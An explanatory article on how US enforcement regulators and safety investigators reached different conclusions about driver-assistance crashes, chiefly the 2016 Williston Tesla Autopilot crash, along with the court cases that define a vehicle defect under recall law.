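# Why enforcement regulators and safety investigators disagree about the same AI failure

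## What each body is asked to decide

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S steering under its driver-assistance system hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that can order vehicle recalls, examined the system and found no defect. Eight months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it. Both conclusions appear in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

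Up to six kinds of body may examine a serious failure of an automated system. An enforcement regulator such as NHTSA can order a recall, fine a company or suspend a permit. A safety investigator such as the NTSB establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes, but cannot order them. State licensing authorities, prosecutors, civil courts and the company that made the system may also examine the same event for their own purposes. Most of the experience with such failures comes from road vehicles. In 1966 Congress passed the vehicle-defect law that NHTSA enforces, and the NTSB dates from 1967, so both are much older than software that can steer a car.

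How much a human driver was supposed to be doing matters to all of these bodies. Engineers describe this with a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the standards organisation SAE International. At Level 2, called partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, which NHTSA and the press commonly call driver-assistance systems. At Level 4, an automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human driver, as in the robotaxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, places, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed the system. A maker can enforce the domain in software, so the system will not switch on outside it, or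 describe it in the manual and leave the driver to comply.

### One crash, several bodies

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in the front room. The driver told police that he had Full Self-Driving on. Within four weeks, five of the six kinds of body were working on the case.

Tesla published its own account four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. A company wants to know what its product did and whether it must do anything about it, and only the company can rewrite the software. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) states that a manufacturer is also legally required to report a safety-related defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that the defect existed.

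The NTSB opened an investigation the same month. Its task is to determine the probable cause and recommend changes that would prevent a repeat. "Probable cause" here means the board's formal statement of what brought an accident about, and is unrelated to the criminal-law term. The board may also name contributing factors, including the conduct of companies and regulators. The investigation does not assign blame. The board's regulations exclude questions of rights and liabilities, and a statute keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board's first account of the Katy crash, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), gave only preliminary facts. The car's data showed that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the software, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

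NHTSA also examined the Katy crash, through a special crash investigation, which is an engineering study of a single unusual crash. These studies add to the agency's knowledge but do not by themselves determine whether a product is defective. The Katy investigation was one of 46 that NHTSA had opened in a decade on Tesla's driver-assistance and self-driving technology, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026). As a regulator, NHTSA has to decide whether a whole population of vehicles shares a fault that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. If so, the manufacturer must tell the owners and fix the fault free of charge.

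Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its preliminary facts. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person, or occasionally a company, committed a crime, and the result is a conviction and sentence or an acquittal. The NTSB takes no part in this. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains that the police or the FBI take the lead if a transport disaster turns out to be a criminal act. Both inquiries can proceed at the same time when a driver may have committed a crime but the safety problem may extend beyond that driver. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case still had no trial date, although the NTSB was about to finish its investigation.

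The dead woman's family sued both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). A civil court decides whether a defendant owes someone compensation. It can compel the parties to produce evidence and award damages, though they may settle before it does either. Its judgment does not require a manufacturer to repair anyone else's car, but NHTSA's staff read lawsuits for signs of a defect.

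States register vehicles and regulate how people and companies operate them on public roads. A state can take away a driver's licence and, where it requires a permit for driverless cars, restrict or suspend a fleet. A recall does not replace this power over operation. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, complains that Waymo faced no visible state penalty after its cars passed stopped school buses dozens of times, when a human driver with that record would probably have lost their licence. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he suggests a points system for robotaxis like the one for human drivers.

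| Body | Question | Powers | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement regulator (NHTSA) | Do these vehicles contain a safety-related defect? | Demand information, order a recall, seek fines | Closure of the inquiry, or a recall request or order | In a recall, the maker notifies owners and provides a free remedy |
| Safety investigator (NTSB) | Why did this accident happen, and what would prevent another? | Gather evidence; cannot order changes | Probable cause, contributing factors, recommendations | Recipients reply and the NTSB tracks the replies |
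| State licensing authority | May this driver or fleet keep using the roads? | Grant, restrict or suspend permission | Licence or permit decision | Driving continues, changes or stops in that state |
| Prosecutor | Did someone commit a crime? | Bring charges | A criminal case and verdict | Sentence or acquittal |
| Civil court | Does a defendant owe compensation? | Compel evidence, award damages | Judgment, unless the parties settle | Payment, or dismissal of the claim |
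| Company | What did our product do, and must we act? | Change the software, pause a service, file a recall | Internal findings, an update, a recall report | NHTSA monitors any recall |

### How a defect inquiry runs

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts with reports from vehicle owners and manufacturers. Owners sent it 20,262 complaints in the first three months of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. Manufacturers report regularly on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and faults that their own staff or dealers have noticed. Screeners discard reports unrelated to vehicle safety, such as those about poor upholstery or a bad road surface, and look for patterns in the rest.

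Investigators then place a suspected fault on a grid of severity against frequency. Severity depends on how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether a driver would notice it coming. In NHTSA's published generic version, a fault that could kill without warning reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels, while one that could kill but gives the driver good warning reaches it at the fourth. The grid helps the office choose which suspected faults to investigate formally.

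Members of the public can file a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days. On 9 October, NHTSA (2026) took up a petition from someone who alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner sent three links to video footage as evidence.

A formal inquiry normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator publishes a short document defining the suspected defect, then asks the manufacturer for technical records and details of related complaints, claims and crashes. If the answers do not settle the question, the office moves to an engineering analysis, in which it can test vehicles at NHTSA's research centre and write to rival manufacturers for comparison. NHTSA took that step in spring 2026 with an inquiry it had opened in 2024, after crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers in fog and other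 poor visibility. Condon reported that the move could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

If the evidence is insufficient, the office closes the inquiry and takes no further action unless new information turns up. If the evidence is sufficient and the manufacturer still has not acted, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the case before the office sends a letter requesting a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA may formally decide that the defect exists and order a recall, and the Justice Department may sue in federal court.

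Few cases go that far. Manufacturers usually file a recall while the inquiry is still running, and very often before one starts. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA counted 226 new recalls and nine new investigations. On 6 May 2026, it opened a preliminary evaluation of the self-driving system developed by Avride, after identifying 16 crashes. On 20 August, it received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, whose software might change lanes without yielding. The company was to update them all by the end of that month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

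In any recall, the manufacturer must notify owners within 60 days and report for at least six quarters on how many vehicles it has repaired. A software repair may come before the recall filing. Waymo announced in December 2025 that it would file a recall over its cars' behaviour near school buses, but it had already installed new software in November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. NHTSA can open a recall query if it doubts that a remedy has worked. It opened one into the Waymo recall in November 2026, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

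NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The earlier targets were 120 days and one year. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), auditors at the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that 26 of the 27 investigations they sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed the earlier targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average and engineering analyses for 1,001. In a sample of eight investigations from 2021, preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days and the one engineering analysis had taken 307, but half of the eight were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages must be longer. According to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines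 in Defect Probes* (2023), Sophie Shulman, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, responded that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before it holds a manufacturer to account.

### How an NTSB investigation runs

The NTSB has about 400 employees to cover aviation, rail, road, sea and pipelines, so it investigates very few of the country's road crashes. It usually starts investigating right after an accident. Occasionally it starts later, when another authority's inquiry has exposed a safety issue, as happened with the Williston crash.

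Investigators gather evidence at the scene and work in groups, one for each area of expertise. Through the party system, the board lets companies and other organisations join these groups to supply facts and technical knowledge. For a 2024 crash in San Antonio, again involving BlueCruise, the NTSB named Ford and the city's police department as parties. Everyone a party assigns reports to the NTSB, and the NTSB's *The Party System* excludes people in legal or litigation roles. Parties also sign an agreement that controls what they may disclose and generally rules out contact with the media, according to workshop slides from the Federal Transit Administration (2018).

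The NTSB issues a preliminary report within about 30 days, as Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* noted of the Katy case. The report contains early facts and no finding on cause. The NTSB (2021) told readers of its preliminary report on an earlier Tesla crash in Texas not to draw conclusions about the cause. The same caution applies to the Katy report. Press coverage took the accelerator data to suggest that the software was not to blame, but the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

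Over the following months, the groups interview witnesses, run laboratory tests and study data. Each group's chairman writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public docket, the open file of the investigation. The board sometimes holds an investigative hearing to collect more facts, and the NTSB stresses that board members do not deliberate there. The parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they may submit proposed findings and recommendations, which also go into the docket.

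NTSB staff then draft a report with a sequence of events, an analysis and a proposed probable cause. In some cases an office director can approve it. In others the board members debate and vote on it at a public meeting, where the parties and the victims' families may not address them. The NTSB tries to complete the whole process in 12 to 24 months. The two BlueCruise investigations took slightly longer. The crashes happened on 24 February and 3 March 2024, and the board met on 31 March 2026. That day it released a synopsis, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which listed its findings without the reasoning behind them. The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation in a letter dated 14 April. NHTSA was investigating BlueCruise over the same period, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two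 Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

The NTSB addresses each safety recommendation to a named recipient, which may decline it. In the BlueCruise cases, the board asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford for stronger federal standards on partial automation, crash-data recording, better monitoring of distracted drivers and changes to BlueCruise that would curb excessive speeding. NTSB staff follow up with recipients, record whether they have replied and judge whether the reply is acceptable. According to Claims Journal, transport companies typically adopt the board's recommendations. The response has been weaker in automated driving. Koopman lists six recommendations, the oldest from 2015, on which the NTSB rated the replies from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable.

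## The 2016 Tesla crash in Florida: one record, two conclusions

The Williston crash is still a good case for comparing the two agencies, even though it is ten years old and Tesla replaced the software involved within months. Both agencies published their reasoning at length and used data from the same car. They agreed on almost everything that happened on the road, but disagreed about how to judge a driver-assistance system that lets its driver stop paying attention.

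### The crash

At 4:36 on a Saturday afternoon, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving east on US Highway 27A in a 2015 Model S. The highway there has two lanes in each direction, a wide grass median, and side roads and driveways that open directly onto it. The sky was clear and the road was dry. A truck coming the other way turned left across Brown's lanes, and the car hit its trailer at 74 mph. The car passed under the trailer, losing its roof, then went through two fences and hit a utility pole. Brown died at the scene. The truck driver was unhurt, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

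Brown was using Autopilot, a Tesla package that included a cruise control that held a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead, and a function that steered the car within its lane. The NTSB calculated from data supplied by Tesla that Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total. Seven times it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime, but it never reached the second, louder chime. Brown's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and neither he nor the car braked.

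The driver had plenty of practice with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), which was separate from the defect inquiry, reported that Autopilot was in use for 81 percent of the car's mileage since October 2015, or about 26,000 miles. Nobody has established what he was doing just before the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive. Press reports mentioned a portable DVD player, but NHTSA's crash investigators found none. They did find a broken laptop and, on the passenger seat's frame, a mount that fitted it.

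Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA, which sent its crash investigators to Florida in June and opened a defect inquiry, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016. The NTSB sent a team on 13 July. By then the truck's tractor unit was back in service, and the NTSB never examined it.

### NHTSA's defect inquiry

PE16-007 was a preliminary evaluation covering 43,781 Model S and Model X cars from model years 2014 to 2016. NHTSA defined the suspected defect as automatic emergency braking or Autopilot that "may not function as designed". The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), discusses the brakes before the driver.

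Emergency braking in 2016 was designed to prevent rear-end collisions. Tesla's version braked only if the camera and the radar both detected a threat. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road fit neither pattern. NHTSA already knew of this weakness. A research project it had sponsored reported in 2011 that emergency braking could not respond reliably to crossing traffic. A crossing vehicle comes into view very late, and a system tuned to catch it might also brake when there was no danger.

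To find out whether Tesla's brakes were worse than other companies', the agency ran track tests. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300*, drove the two cars at dummy vehicles in five scenarios. In three, the dummy was ahead in the same lane and was stationary, moving slowly or braking. In the other two, it crossed the car's path. Both cars avoided most of the rear-end collisions. The Tesla did slightly worse in the hardest of these tests, which involved approaching a 10 mph dummy at 25 mph with cruise control off. The Tesla hit the dummy in all three runs, and the Mercedes hit it in one of three. Neither car responded effectively to the crossing vehicles.

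NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking, and none indicated that it had designed its systems, up to model year 2016, to stop for crossing traffic. The agency concluded that Tesla's emergency braking matched the industry's state of the art and that the Florida crash was beyond what anyone could expect it to handle.

The driver's role was harder to judge. NHTSA subpoenaed Tesla's records of other crashes in which an airbag had gone off while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds of it being switched off. Many seemed to involve drivers who were going too fast for the conditions, were distracted, or were confused about whether Autopilot was on. Most of these crashes developed in less than three or four seconds. Brown had at least seven seconds, and NHTSA called a distraction of that length "uncommon, but foreseeable".

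The word "foreseeable" has legal weight because a risk from foreseeable misuse can itself count as a safety-related defect. NHTSA therefore issued a Special Order requiring Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered and what it had done about them. Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and the company had built and tested safeguards. NHTSA concluded that these steps appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk. It gave this reasoning in one paragraph and did not describe Tesla's tests or give any measure of how well the safeguards kept drivers watching the road.

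In September 2016, while the inquiry was open, Tesla also released version 8 of its software, which changed the timing of the warnings and locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip if they repeatedly failed to respond. NHTSA said the change further reinforced the need to stay engaged. It also reported that the cars' crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering function. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019) later disputed that figure.

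In a footnote, NHTSA acknowledged that other jurisdictions had raised concerns about the name "Autopilot" but said the issue was outside the scope of its investigation. The investigation therefore considered whether drivers paid enough attention, but not whether the name might have led them to pay less.

NHTSA closed the case on 19 January 2017. It had not identified a defect trend "at this time" and did not think further examination was warranted. It added that the closure "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists", and it reserved the right to act later.

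Many people thought the closure of the investigation cleared the technology. *US ends probe of Tesla fatal crash without seeking recall* (Krisher, Lowy and Durbin, 2017) quoted an industry analyst who concluded that a driver's inattention is "not the technology's fault". *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision* (2017), from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, went further and described the investigation as having fully addressed concerns about driver attention.

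NHTSA's spokesman, Bryan Thomas, was more guarded. He told reporters that manufacturers should design "with the inattentive driver in mind", a phrase that also appears in the closing report. Mobileye, which made the car's camera system, said it had warned Tesla against letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate. When reporters asked Thomas about Mobileye, he said investigators had evaluated its statements and still found no defect, according to Krisher and colleagues.

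### The NTSB's investigation

The NTSB adopted its report on 12 September 2017. It accepted NHTSA's findings on the brakes and cited the track tests and the survey of manufacturers. Tesla had not designed the car to recognise a truck crossing its path, and the car did not recognise this one. The NTSB started its analysis from that limitation. If the car cannot detect crossing traffic, the driver has to, so the system's safety depends on the driver's attention. The investigators looked at the roads on which Tesla let people use Autopilot and at how the car checked that the driver was paying attention.

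According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads. Vehicles join and leave limited-access roads by ramps, so there is no crossing traffic. Brown had used Autopilot on two roads that day, and neither was limited-access. He spent most of the trip on State Road 24, which has one lane in each direction and no divider. The car's software classed it as "non-preferred" but let him use Autopilot there at up to 5 mph above the speed limit. On US-27A, a "preferred" road, he could have set the car to 90 mph.

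The car enforced some of Tesla's rules, such as refusing to start Autopilot unless the driver had fastened the seat belt. But the rule about road types existed only in the manual, even though the car had the satellite positioning and map data to distinguish them. The NTSB concluded that the risk of misuse remains as long as manufacturers let drivers choose which roads to use such systems on.

The car monitored the driver by measuring torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough to register. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on conditions. At lower speeds, the car gave no warning except on some curves. The NTSB called torque "a poor surrogate" for attention, because driving is a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It also cited research showing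 that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods.

There were alternatives to Tesla's way of monitoring drivers. Cadillac was about to sell a car with a small infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head position. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had adopted a rule that would require lane-keeping systems to warn a driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off after a minute.

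The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Either driver could have prevented the crash.

In its statement of probable cause, the board attributed the crash to both drivers. The truck driver had not given way, and Brown had relied too heavily on the automation, so he was not paying attention and did not react to the truck. The board also found that Autopilot's "operational design" had contributed to Brown's overreliance, because it permitted his "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the automation in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance and warnings.

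The truck driver comes first in that statement, yet none of the board's recommendations concerned his conduct. C. Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, warned readers about this in a post to a system-safety mailing list. In *NTSB report on the Tesla Crash* (2017), he wrote that anyone who read only the probable cause would reach the wrong conclusions about what the investigation had found, and that the findings and recommendations told the real story. The seven new recommendations were:

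- The Department of Transportation should define the data needed to understand how an automated control system behaved in a crash.
- NHTSA should use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, so that the data are readily available to investigators and regulators.
- NHTSA should set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on.
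- NHTSA should develop a way to verify that manufacturers of Level 2 systems limit them to the conditions for which they designed them.
- Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo should build in those limits.
- The same six companies should find more effective ways to sense whether a driver is engaged, and to alert one who is not.
- Two trade associations should tell their members why the limits matter.

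The board also repeated two recommendations from 2013, which asked NHTSA to set standards for equipment that lets vehicles exchange warnings by radio, and then to require it. A car that can exchange signals with a truck does not need a camera to recognise the side of the trailer.

Board member Christopher Hart added a concurring statement, which the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart described the crash as an example of what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can". He doubted that many owners read their manuals, and he thought the word "Autopilot" might lead the public to believe they don't need to pay attention. Airline pilots know they still have work to do when the autopilot is on, but car buyers may not. The board's 13 findings do not include this criticism of the name.

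Sumwalt was blunter in public. He attributed the death to human error combined with insufficient safeguards and said the collision "should not have happened", according to the board's press release, reposted by the Center for Auto Safety as *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017). Tesla replied that Autopilot "significantly increases safety", citing an earlier government study, and said it would evaluate the recommendations, according to Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). Brown's family had already rejected the idea that the car had killed him, saying there had been a small window of time in which neither he nor the car noticed the truck.

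### Where the two accounts part

| Point | NHTSA, January 2017 | NTSB, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the car did not brake | No manufacturer had designed its brakes for crossing traffic | Agreed, citing NHTSA's work |
| Time available to Brown | At least 7 seconds | Up to 10.4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | No figure in the closing report | 25 seconds in 37 minutes |
| Use on unsuitable roads | Possible on any road; the driver is responsible for the choice | Possible on any road with adequate lane markings; the car should prevent it |
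| Software update of September 2016 | Further reinforced driver engagement | Still allowed use on unsuitable roads |
| The name "Autopilot" | Outside the scope | Criticised by two members, with no finding |
| Conclusion about the design | No defect trend identified | Contributed to the driver's overreliance |

The two reaction times differ because they measure different things. The NTSB divided the distance from the crest of the hill to the point of impact, 1,132 feet, by the car's speed. NHTSA's crash investigators put a similar-sized car and a truck at the intersection and recorded where the car's driver could see the whole truck and the intersection, which gave about 7.25 seconds. By either estimate, an attentive driver had time to brake.

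NHTSA's defect report also left out the record of Brown's hands. It described the warning system in detail, including the delay before each chime, but not how the system had worked on the day of the crash. NHTSA's crash investigators had the same alert data as the NTSB. Herrera (2018), one of the agency's investigators, presented the seven messages, the six chimes and the 37 minutes of Autopilot to an engineering audience in *Special Crash Investigations Program*. That was a year after the defect inquiry closed, so the defect staff may not have had the figures when they wrote their report. The NTSB built much of its case on those figures, which show that Brown responded to the warnings just enough to silence them.

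The comparison with the Mercedes was a fair test of brakes, but it has a similar gap. Forkenbrock and colleagues noted that the Mercedes allowed its steering and speed automation to work together for only a short time, typically seconds, whereas the Tesla allowed this for an extended period. A driver of the Mercedes could hardly have spent almost six minutes without touching the wheel, as Brown did at one point. NHTSA's closing report compared the cars' braking but did not mention this difference, which bears directly on the NTSB's conclusion.

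The agencies even had different descriptions of where Tesla meant people to use Autopilot. NHTSA reported Tesla's account that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. US-27A has a divider at the crash site, so by that account Brown was inside the operational design domain when he died. The NTSB relied on the manual's references to limited-access roads, which put him outside it. Hart conceded that US-27A is "arguably a highway". The NTSB's complaint is therefore strongest about State Road 24, where the crash did not happen. A software lock restricting Autopilot to divided highways would not have saved Brown, but one restricting it to roads with ramps would have kept it off at the crash site.

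The monitoring update that NHTSA counted in Tesla's favour might have made no difference in this crash, unless earlier warnings had changed Brown's habits or locked him out of the system. Version 8 of the software warned a driver with no vehicle ahead after two minutes at highway speed. Brown had adjusted his cruise speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and NHTSA listed such adjustments among the signs of engagement that the system looked for. If that adjustment reset the two-minute timer, the updated software would not have warned him before the impact. The European rule would have produced a warning and then a shutdown in that time, assuming his hands were off the wheel.

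Both agencies accepted that the car had performed as designed, but they drew different conclusions. NHTSA took this as evidence against a defect in the brakes, especially since every other manufacturer's brakes had the same limitation. The NTSB saw a reason to examine the design, because a system that fails to detect a truck while working properly will do so again. Its concern extended to the rest of the industry, so it addressed its recommendations on road limits and driver monitoring to six manufacturers.

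NHTSA did more than check whether the car matched its specifications. In the same closing report, it listed points that designers of Level 2 systems should consider, including restricting a system's availability on roads outside its intended environment. It observed that Tesla's software let drivers use the system on any type of road. It also called long distractions foreseeable and accepted that drivers do not always read manuals. The NTSB concluded from largely the same premises that the design had contributed to the crash. NHTSA did not reach that conclusion because it judged that Tesla's warnings and monitoring had dealt with the risk, and left the choice of road to the driver.

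The disagreement is therefore over whether permitting misuse is a design fault when the manufacturer has warned against it. NHTSA's answer had some merit, because it was considering 43,781 cars, and in most of the crashes it reviewed the driver had only a few seconds to react, so a case like Brown's was unusual. Tesla had also put warnings in the manual, in a user agreement and on the screen every time a driver switched Autosteer on. But the NTSB had evidence of how one experienced user behaved under those warnings. The system detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings had addressed the risk. In a later inquiry, NHTSA itself concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in certain circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

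## The case that the bodies answer different legal questions

NHTSA and the NTSB may both have been right about the Williston crash, because a class of cars can be free of legal defects even though its design contributed to one driver's death. NHTSA looks for a defect across a whole class of vehicles and may have to prove it in court, while the NTSB explains a single accident and no judge reviews its explanation.

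Whether this defence works depends on what the law means by a defect. The vehicle-safety statute of 1966 defines the term circularly, to include "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, clarified the term in four cases between 1975 and 1988. General Motors (GM) was the manufacturer in all four, so lawyers refer to them by the product at issue: *Wheels*, *Pitman Arms*, *Carburetors* and *X-Cars*.

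### What counts as a defect

In the 1960 to 1965 model years, GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel. Some of the wheels broke, often on trucks whose owners had mounted campers on them. GM blamed overloading and said a part is not defective if it fails only when owners ignore the instructions. The government's lawyers said the cause was irrelevant. They had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and argued that a large number of failures was itself a defect. The trial judge agreed and ruled against GM without a trial.

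Judge Leventhal (1975) rejected both positions on appeal in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*. He held that a vehicle or part is defective if it fails a "significant" number of times in normal use. Normal use includes what he called ordinary abuse, which is misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading or poor maintenance. It excludes gross abuse, which nobody could expect a designer to allow for. A wheel that collapses under four times its specified load is not defective, and neither is a tyre that wears out with age.

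A "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number, and it need not be a substantial share of the parts produced. Whether a number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

The government does not have to explain why a part fails, because the record of failures can be enough. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, a court presumes that the failures happened in normal use, and the manufacturer has to prove gross abuse. Without that presumption, the government would have had to show that hundreds of truck owners had never badly overloaded their trucks.

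A manufacturer's warnings alone do not settle what is foreseeable. GM had written to owners in 1969 to warn them against overloading, and Leventhal held that the letters were no defence, partly because they did not admit to any defect. He also described evidence that GM had led owners to expect more of the trucks. A plate on each one gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated at 5,500 to 6,700. A 1965 brochure showed a pickup carrying a large camper and towing a boat, and many dealers told buyers that the truck could take such a load. By the same reasoning, a driver-assistance system's name and advertising help determine what misuse its manufacturer should expect, but NHTSA left the name "Autopilot" out of its Williston inquiry.

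The court sent the case back for a trial on whether the owners had grossly abused their trucks, without finding the wheels defective. GM settled instead and recalled the wheels, according to NHTSA's *Enforcement Litigation*, a memo from the late 1970s on the agency's court cases.

NHTSA (2016) applied this case law to automation in its Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, issued on 20 September 2016, while the Williston inquiry was open. The bulletin is not binding, but it shows how the agency read its own powers. NHTSA regards software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment. The agency relies on the record of failures when nobody knows why a system fails, but it does not need to count them if the cause is known. For software with a known fault, the agency wrote, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures".

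This makes sense for software because every car running the same version has the same fault. Suppose an engineer finds an error that would make a car ignore a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. Every car with that version already has the defect, even if none has yet been driven in those conditions. In a batch of wheels, by contrast, some may be badly made and others sound, and only use will show which.

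### Unreasonable risk

A defect leads to a mandatory recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when an accident happens. The government usually establishes a defect from past failures, but whether the risk is unreasonable depends on the harm the defect is likely to do in the vehicles' remaining years on the road.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the *Pitman Arms* case, concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent model years. It conceded the defect but argued that the arms broke only under high stress, as in parking and tight turns at low speed. About 40,000 of the cars were still in use, and GM's expert predicted that further failures would cause two injuries, with a less than 1 percent chance of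 a death. The judges ruled for the government in a single paragraph. They reasoned that the risk was unreasonable because the arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver loses control of the car when the part fails.

Leventhal dissented in part, because he wanted GM to have a chance to show that the failures happened only where losing the steering was harmless. His opinion, which is not the court's ruling, also explains why recall law deals with classes of vehicles. He reasoned that every factory turns out some "lemons", that eliminating them would make cars too expensive, and that buyers accept the danger as part of driving. But a defect in a vital part that runs through a whole class of cars creates a strong presumption of unreasonable risk.

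In *Carburetors*, later the same year, GM again admitted the defect and disputed the risk. A metal plug in the carburetors of some 1965 and 1966 cars could come loose and spill fuel onto the engine. There were at least 665 reports of engine fires in vehicles with this carburetor. GM predicted at most three more injuries. Writing for the court in *U.S. v. General Motors Corp*, Wright (1977) assumed that this forecast was accurate and still found the risk unreasonable, because an engine fire is very dangerous and some fires were certain to happen. He also pointed out that about seven years earlier NHTSA had decided against requiring a notice to owners, relying largely on GM's prediction that failures would fall sharply, which proved wholly inaccurate.

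So NHTSA can act before anyone dies, and it usually does. The Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Public Comments on NHTSA Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02* (2016) says that in the vast majority of recalls, nobody has been killed or injured. In its memo, NHTSA had argued for treating some failures as safety-related in every case, including fires and the loss of steering or brakes, because accidents are hard to prove. Police reports may count as hearsay, and owners often repair the car before anyone can examine it. One judge had suggested that the government bring to court every owner who had reported an accident, along with their mechanics and doctors.

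Leventhal concluded from the 1966 Senate hearings that Congress had chosen the word "unreasonable" to allow a common-sense balance between safety and expense, so manufacturers do not have to build parts that never fail.

### What NHTSA could not prove in the X-cars case

The X-cars were a line of GM cars for the 1980 model year. NHTSA alleged that their rear wheels locked too early under braking, which could make the car spin. The trial took 113 days in court. Twelve drivers described sudden spins in person, and 41 more did so in depositions. By February 1985 the agency had more than 4,000 complaints it was prepared to classify as probable cases. It also had internal documents in which GM staff had raised the problem before production began. The agency lost at trial in 1987 and again on appeal.

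Judge Starr (1988), in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, explained NHTSA's loss by comparing a skid with a broken wheel. A truck wheel should not break during the truck's ordinary life, so a broken one is evidence against the manufacturer, but any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road. NHTSA therefore had to show that these skids were premature, meaning they would not have happened in a car without the defect. Even honest, experienced drivers could not know this. Of the skids they reported, 82.5 percent happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

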